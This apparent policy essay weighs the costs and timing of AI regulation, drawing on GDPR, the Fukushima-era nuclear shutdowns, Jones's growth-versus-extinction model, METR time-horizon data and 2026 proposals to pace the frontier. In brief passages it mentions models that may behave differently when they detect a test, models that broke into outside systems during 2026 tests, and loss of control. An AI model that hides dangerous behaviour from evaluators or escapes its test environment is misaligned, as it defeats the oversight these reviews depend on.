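AI may also make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI agents will run safety tests, write transparency reports and file incident reports. It suggests that lawmakers pass some rules early but have them take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Automation would not ease the burden of a rule that requires waiting, such as a six-month delay before a developer may release a model's weights. Letting an AI write its developer's safety reports is also circular, since those reports are supposed to establish whether the AI can be trusted.

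Enforcement need not be ruinous either. California's random workplace inspections cut injuries without measurable job loss.

### The apps that never appeared

Researchers have trouble counting products that nobody launches because they leave few traces. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began restricting how companies use personal data in May 2018. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

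*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

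Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss did little harm. The new apps that were never launched matter more. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would get 32 percent less value from apps in the long run.

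GDPR protects people in the EU wherever a developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the Play Store around 2018 may explain part of the fall. The 32 percent figure also excludes the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Apps became less intrusive, though this trend began before the law took effect.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a study of venture capital by Jia, Jin and Wagman, had a better comparison group. It compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. After May 2018, European companies got fewer deals and less money, and the newest companies were affected most. DCI's *Analysis: GDPR data regulation hurts EU economic growth*, a press release from an organisation that had supported one of the researchers, reports falls of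 26.1 percent in the number of monthly deals and 33.8 percent in the average amount per deal.

Some of that money went elsewhere. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, that investors moved toward companies closer to home and that American investors did fewer deals in the EU. If an American investor backs a company in Texas instead of one in Berlin, Europe has one fewer company, but the worldwide total may be unchanged. Governments therefore have a reason to fear strict AI rules that their neighbours don't share, even when the rules would cost the world as a whole very little.

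Companies may hold back before a rule exists. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell 35 percent after a legal change that might have made companies liable for more of the harm.

Researchers have studied the benefits of GDPR much less than its costs, according to *Cybersecurity* (2025) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL estimates that one GDPR duty, telling people when their data has leaked, has prevented €585 million to €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft in the EU. Companies received 82 percent of that benefit, according to CNIL's full study. The estimate is based on a fall in identity theft of 2.5 to 6.1 percent, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *CNIL says that GDPR contributes to savings in cyber security*. CNIL enforces the law and has an interest in finding benefits, but its estimate covers only one crime and one of the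 law's many duties.

The frontier safety laws in California and New York are less likely to cause this kind of loss because they apply mainly to the largest developers. GDPR applied to a student with a free app as well as to Google.

### The nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Over the next two and a half years Japan stopped all its reactors, and Germany decided to close its own. Economists have since compared the harm from these decisions with the harm from the accident.

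Japanese power companies replaced the reactors with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. People used less heating, and more of them died in cold weather. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which have 28 percent of the country's population.

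Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi report in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that the accident's radiation may eventually kill about 130 people and that the evacuation killed an estimated 1,232. They conclude that higher prices killed more people in four years than the accident did, if the rest of the country responded as the cities did. But most of the deaths they attribute to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

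In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That version also put the total cost at $12.2 billion, well above the published range, so its death estimate may be too high.

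The benefit of a shutdown is the accidents it prevents, which no study can observe. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to consider the German shutdown worthwhile. Germany might have faced some of the cost later anyway, because it had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima.

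The shutdowns show that the harm from abandoning a technology depends on what people use instead. Coal was a deadly replacement for nuclear power. If governments halted frontier AI, people would keep using today's models and medicine, but some cures would come late or never. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how large the danger is. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from decades of experience, and even a terrible accident leaves most of the world unharmed. They have no comparable experience with loss of control of AI, which could harm most of the world. The German figures therefore cannot show that a halt to AI would be a mistake.

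A safety standard might have prevented much of the harm at Fukushima Daiichi. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake but shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. A stricter rule on tsunami defences, properly enforced, would have cost far less than closing reactors in two countries.

### Whether standards help a technology spread

Standards may also speed up adoption, because buyers are more willing to use a product if someone has checked it. The evidence comes mostly from older industries. In a 2010 paper, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies with and without certification to ISO 9001, a standard for quality management. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster.

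Companies chose whether to seek certification, so better-run ones may have been more likely to apply. The study also measured sales rather than trust. Still, a certificate is most useful to customers who cannot inspect a supplier themselves, and few customers can inspect an AI model. The AI equivalent, ISO/IEC 42001, is too new for a similar study.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

No past case can show what risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth, so economists have tried to answer the question with models. The best known is by Charles Jones of Stanford, who set it out in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, and a 2024 journal article, *The AI Dilemma*.

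In the simplest version, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year the AI runs, everyone's consumption grows at a rate g, but there is a probability δ that everyone dies. Jones puts v, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as g is larger than δ × v. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, the gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6 percent, so society should go ahead. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so v rises until the gain and the loss are equal. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, an assumption economists call log utility, v rises by g every year. The best time to stop is then when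 v + gT = g/δ, which gives

T = 1/δ − v/g

With these numbers, T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and humanity would have a 67 percent chance of surviving. If δ is 2 percent instead, T is 50 − 60 = −10, so society should never start. T falls from 40 years to zero as the yearly risk rises from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent, and nobody can measure extinction risk that precisely. Jones calls his two values "completely made up".

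The answer also depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ, which also reflects aversion to risk. Log utility corresponds to a γ of 1. When γ is 2, extra consumption matters much less to the rich, and wellbeing has an upper limit. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, society should then run the AI for only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 percent and carries a 4 percent total risk of extinction. When γ is 3, the best length is 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2 percent.

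Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk that would be worth accepting for different benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% yearly growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
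|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than 10 percent growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because medical advances and catastrophes both change people's chance of dying, and extra years do not lose value the way extra money does. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent and γ at 2 would reject an AI that only made people rich but accept one that also doubled their life expectancy. The decision to accept AI can therefore depend as much on its medical benefits as on its dangers.

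Giving more weight to the future produces stranger results. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no medical advances, the acceptable risk for a γ of 3 falls from 2.6 to 0.9 percent, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because longer lives mean more people alive in every later period and the model counts all of them. Few people would accept that gamble, which is a reason to distrust the model when it gives the distant future this much weight.

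Jones also points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse.

A larger problem for decisions about pacing is that this version compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, whereas a delay would mostly postpone the benefits rather than eliminate them. In Jones's scenario AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, so about 0.5 percent of people, or 40 million out of eight billion, would die because of each year of delay. A year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. This rough calculation ignores income and future generations, and it assumes that AI would save lives as soon as society adopted it.

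Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. Tom Houlden added the option of pausing to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*, and in results from code he corrected in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### When waiting is worthwhile

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also model how fast to adopt AI while people are still learning what harm it does. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage could be large and grows with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Without regulation, companies will adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the harm. A rule that treats every industry alike would help, but usually not enough. Regulators might instead vary the rules by industry, for example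 by allowing a new model in translation well before allowing it to run a power grid.

Gans reaches a different conclusion by assuming instead that people discover harms mainly by using AI. Under that assumption, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The argument is strongest when people can reverse adoption, so it applies better to a biased hiring tool than to loss of control.

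Testing before release may offer some of the benefits of both. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer can release a system at once or must try it out in a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator approves or withdraws the system based on the results. They find that a tax on expected harm would work less well, partly because the regulator cannot see how dangerous the developer believes its system is. In theory, their solution works only if the trial reveals the danger, and a model that can detect a test may not show dangerous behaviour during the trial.

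*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) contains the most detailed model of pacing (Li Gan is a different economist from Gans). Gan examines whether a regulator can limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without putting a leading developer more than a year behind schedule, about the time a rival would need to catch up. His numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" forecast. In his model, moving at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

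A developer in Gan's model first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to keep up the original pace, and can use the rest for more safety research. In the strictest version, this cuts the risk from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including all of it in the first two. Few companies could survive two years without serving customers, so a government would probably have to pay for such a plan.

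The result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that puts everything into safety research can halve the danger roughly every three months. Meeting the risk limit takes almost six halvings, or about 17 months of work, and the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline, and the regulator must accept either more danger or a longer delay. If it is as productive as he assumes, the plan of this kind that loses the least value for customers starts with seven and a half months of safety research and loses them 4.1 percent of five years' value.

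## Whether gradual rules can keep pace with AI

Gan's regulator can adjust its policy month by month, but real rules for AI often take years. This is the most serious objection to the incremental approach, because by the time a standard is ready, developers may have replaced the models it was written for. Even some lawmakers who write gradual rules share this worry. In a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

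### How far models move while a standard is written

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth since 2024 has been faster. *METR time horizons*, a post about that update, puts it at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

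In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

The table applies the older and newer rates to several pieces of rule-making, as if each rate had held throughout.

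| Process | Time | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, from signing to the first deadline | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| EU code of practice, from the experts' appointment to the final text | 9 months | 2.4-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Safety frameworks, from Anthropic's first policy to California's law taking effect | 28 months | 16-fold | 128-fold |
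| A typical ISO/IEC standard | 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| EU harmonised standards, from the request to the planned completion | 43 months | 71-fold | 1,700-fold |

If an ISO/IEC committee starts work when models can do one-hour tasks, then by the time it publishes, models would be able to do 35-hour tasks at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they would be able to do tasks of about 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work.

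These multiples do not measure danger. METR has relied mostly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and ordinary work can rarely be checked that way. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, which is too often for an attacker who gets one attempt but not for one who can try a thousand times.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore better established than what models can do at any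 given time.

Danger can also rise in jumps. A single doubling may determine whether an amateur can build a biological weapon with a model's help, even if the previous doubling made no difference. Some rules become outdated much more slowly than others. A fixed set of test questions may be useless within a year, while a duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers works just as well for a far more capable model. The speed objection is strongest against standards that specify tests and safeguards in detail.

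### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Rule-makers will fall further behind if AI companies can use their models to build better ones, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers first wrote code by hand, then copied snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that write whole files. According to company figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Research progress may not have grown as much, since researchers also have to choose good experiments and wait for the results.

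In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. At twice the old rate, a committee that takes three years to write a standard has to allow for progress that would once have taken six years.

The estimate led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4 percent chance by November. They now all expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They deserve credit for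 updating quickly, but forecasts that change this much after one report are an unreliable basis for a law.

Outsiders also cannot fully check that report, because METR published it with heavy redactions. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. He relies instead on data that OpenAI and Google released about their own AI use. His figures imply that models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmarks would suggest for the same models. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

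Naam's comparison has weaknesses too, some of which he discusses. Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and employees may give models tasks that nobody could complete. An unreliable model can also save a lot of time if people can check its work quickly.

METR's November tests support some of his doubts. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that a decision such as what to research next is harder to check.

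AI is most likely speeding up the parts of AI research whose results can be checked, perhaps enough to double the pace of research at one company. Nobody has shown that this acceleration will sustain itself, but even a doubling would make a three-year standard-setting process look badly outdated.

### Ways to make gradual rules faster

A legislature can pass a broad duty once and let specialists keep the details current. The EU did this with its AI Act and code of practice, and China issued numerical tests six months after its general rules took effect. This partly addresses a warning in Lawfare that the definitions of AI in many bills may not fit later models. Liability law also imposes a general duty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied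 with every AI rule.

Broad duties are vague, so developers have to guess what they require until the guidance arrives. A company that rejects the guidance, as Meta did in Europe, can dispute what the duties mean. Liability usually applies only after somebody has been harmed.

The Montreal Protocol set its first cuts in CFCs years ahead, so governments did not have to negotiate each step. An AI law could lower its computing threshold automatically on a similar timetable. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering equally capable models. California's threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature changes it.

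An automatic formula will set the threshold in the wrong place if progress does not follow the expected rate. If progress slowed, the threshold would soon cover universities and small companies with harmless models. If it sped up, some dangerous models would not be covered.

From 2027, California will review its definitions every year. But a year is three doublings at the faster rate, and the legislature can ignore the review's recommendations. Lawmakers could force a decision by making a rule expire unless they renew it, though Finke points out that a fixed end date also gives interested groups an obvious time to lobby.

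Emergency powers are much faster, as the suspension of Fable 5 under export controls showed, but a developer may not know how long a restriction will last. A week into the suspension, the blogger Mowshowitz put the chance of it ending by 1 July at slightly below even in *AI #173*. Emergency powers would be more predictable if the law stated what justifies their use, how long they last and who can appeal.

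Developers or governments can agree on a limit before they need it and specify what will trigger it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a company should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Protesters who marched through San Francisco on 11 July 2026 wanted a different trigger. They asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026).

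A trigger for a pause can win over people who see no need to pause today, but someone has to decide whether it has been met. According to SmarterX, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research that applies if the company's rate of progress doubles. METR, an evaluator that had seen internal data, could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold, because its central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold and its range extended well to either side.

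### What the calls for pacing ask for

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defends the gradual approach but argues that its next step is overdue. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft.

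Under Amodei's proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk, but only for these dangers and with protections against political favouritism. Unlike a halt, this would stop individual models after a bad result while other development continued. Amodei accepts that AI may one day need rules closer to those for nuclear materials, but does not want to write them yet.

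The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier" (published on 28 July 2026 and reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

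The petition calls for tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). It does not call for anyone to use them, and it sets no limit on the pace of development, date or trigger, which helps to explain its broad support. It had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

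The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By a rough count soon after publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatures show that many senior researchers are worried, but not what most of their colleagues think.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the petition decent but too soft. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He also doubted that security measures would help once AI was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the text understates the danger, but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded version.

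In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and asked companies to slow down now, but not to halt training. Outside evaluators would confirm that each company had taken enough time to align and safeguard its models. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

Amodei compares the evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also observes, less importantly, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

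In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The delay would give people time to study each model before developers used it to build the next one. But developers could still use older models for the same research, and someone would have to decide which models were capable enough for the rule to apply.

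Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8 percent in 14 days and 67 percent in 90 days.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise absurdly small. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, the promise would delay it by 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do. His calculation assumes that people learn nothing useful during the waits, but it shows how much pacing differs from halting. Amodei sees the added time as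 useful for safety work, while Häggström doubts that any such short delay would be enough.

### Slow adoption, rivals and rushed rules

If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, rule-makers probably have more time than the growth figures suggest. Hospitals, banks and public agencies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so a model's abilities can grow 35-fold while its effects on society grow much less. Naam's figures on real work support this view. Slow adoption is a good reason for patience with rules on medical or hiring software.

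Slow adoption is much less reassuring about frontier developers. The models that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, before slow adoption by customers could limit the damage. Criminals can start using a model without going through the kind of approval process a hospital requires. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own products, so automated research could advance quickly even if the rest of the economy changed slowly.

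Another reply is that a slowdown would give someone else the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials fear losing ground to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one developer would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

The effect of a delay depends on its length and the size of the lead. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up about a fifth of that lead, while a one-year halt would use up all of it unless China stopped too. The margin between American companies is smaller. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that they are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the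 national lead while developers slow down.

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead". It needs no agreement with rivals, but it can last only as long as the lead does. He accepts that restraint could help authoritarian governments or concentrate power over AI in too few hands. He also asks opponents of any slowdown what they would do if humanity's survival required one. Staying ahead of rivals would not be enough in that case.

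The third reply is that a rule written in an emergency may be worse than one that comes late. Officials in a hurry may use whatever power they already have, as they did with Fable 5, and may write definitions they later regret. Carlsmith worries that a badly designed restriction could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. But waiting is also dangerous if the harm cannot be undone, whereas a bad rule can usually be repealed.

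This reply supports preparing rules early more than it supports doing nothing. Governments need time to hire inspectors, develop tests and establish legal powers, and they can do this before deciding whether to limit development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the July petition for that reason. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he does not know whether a slowdown will be needed, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to carry one out.
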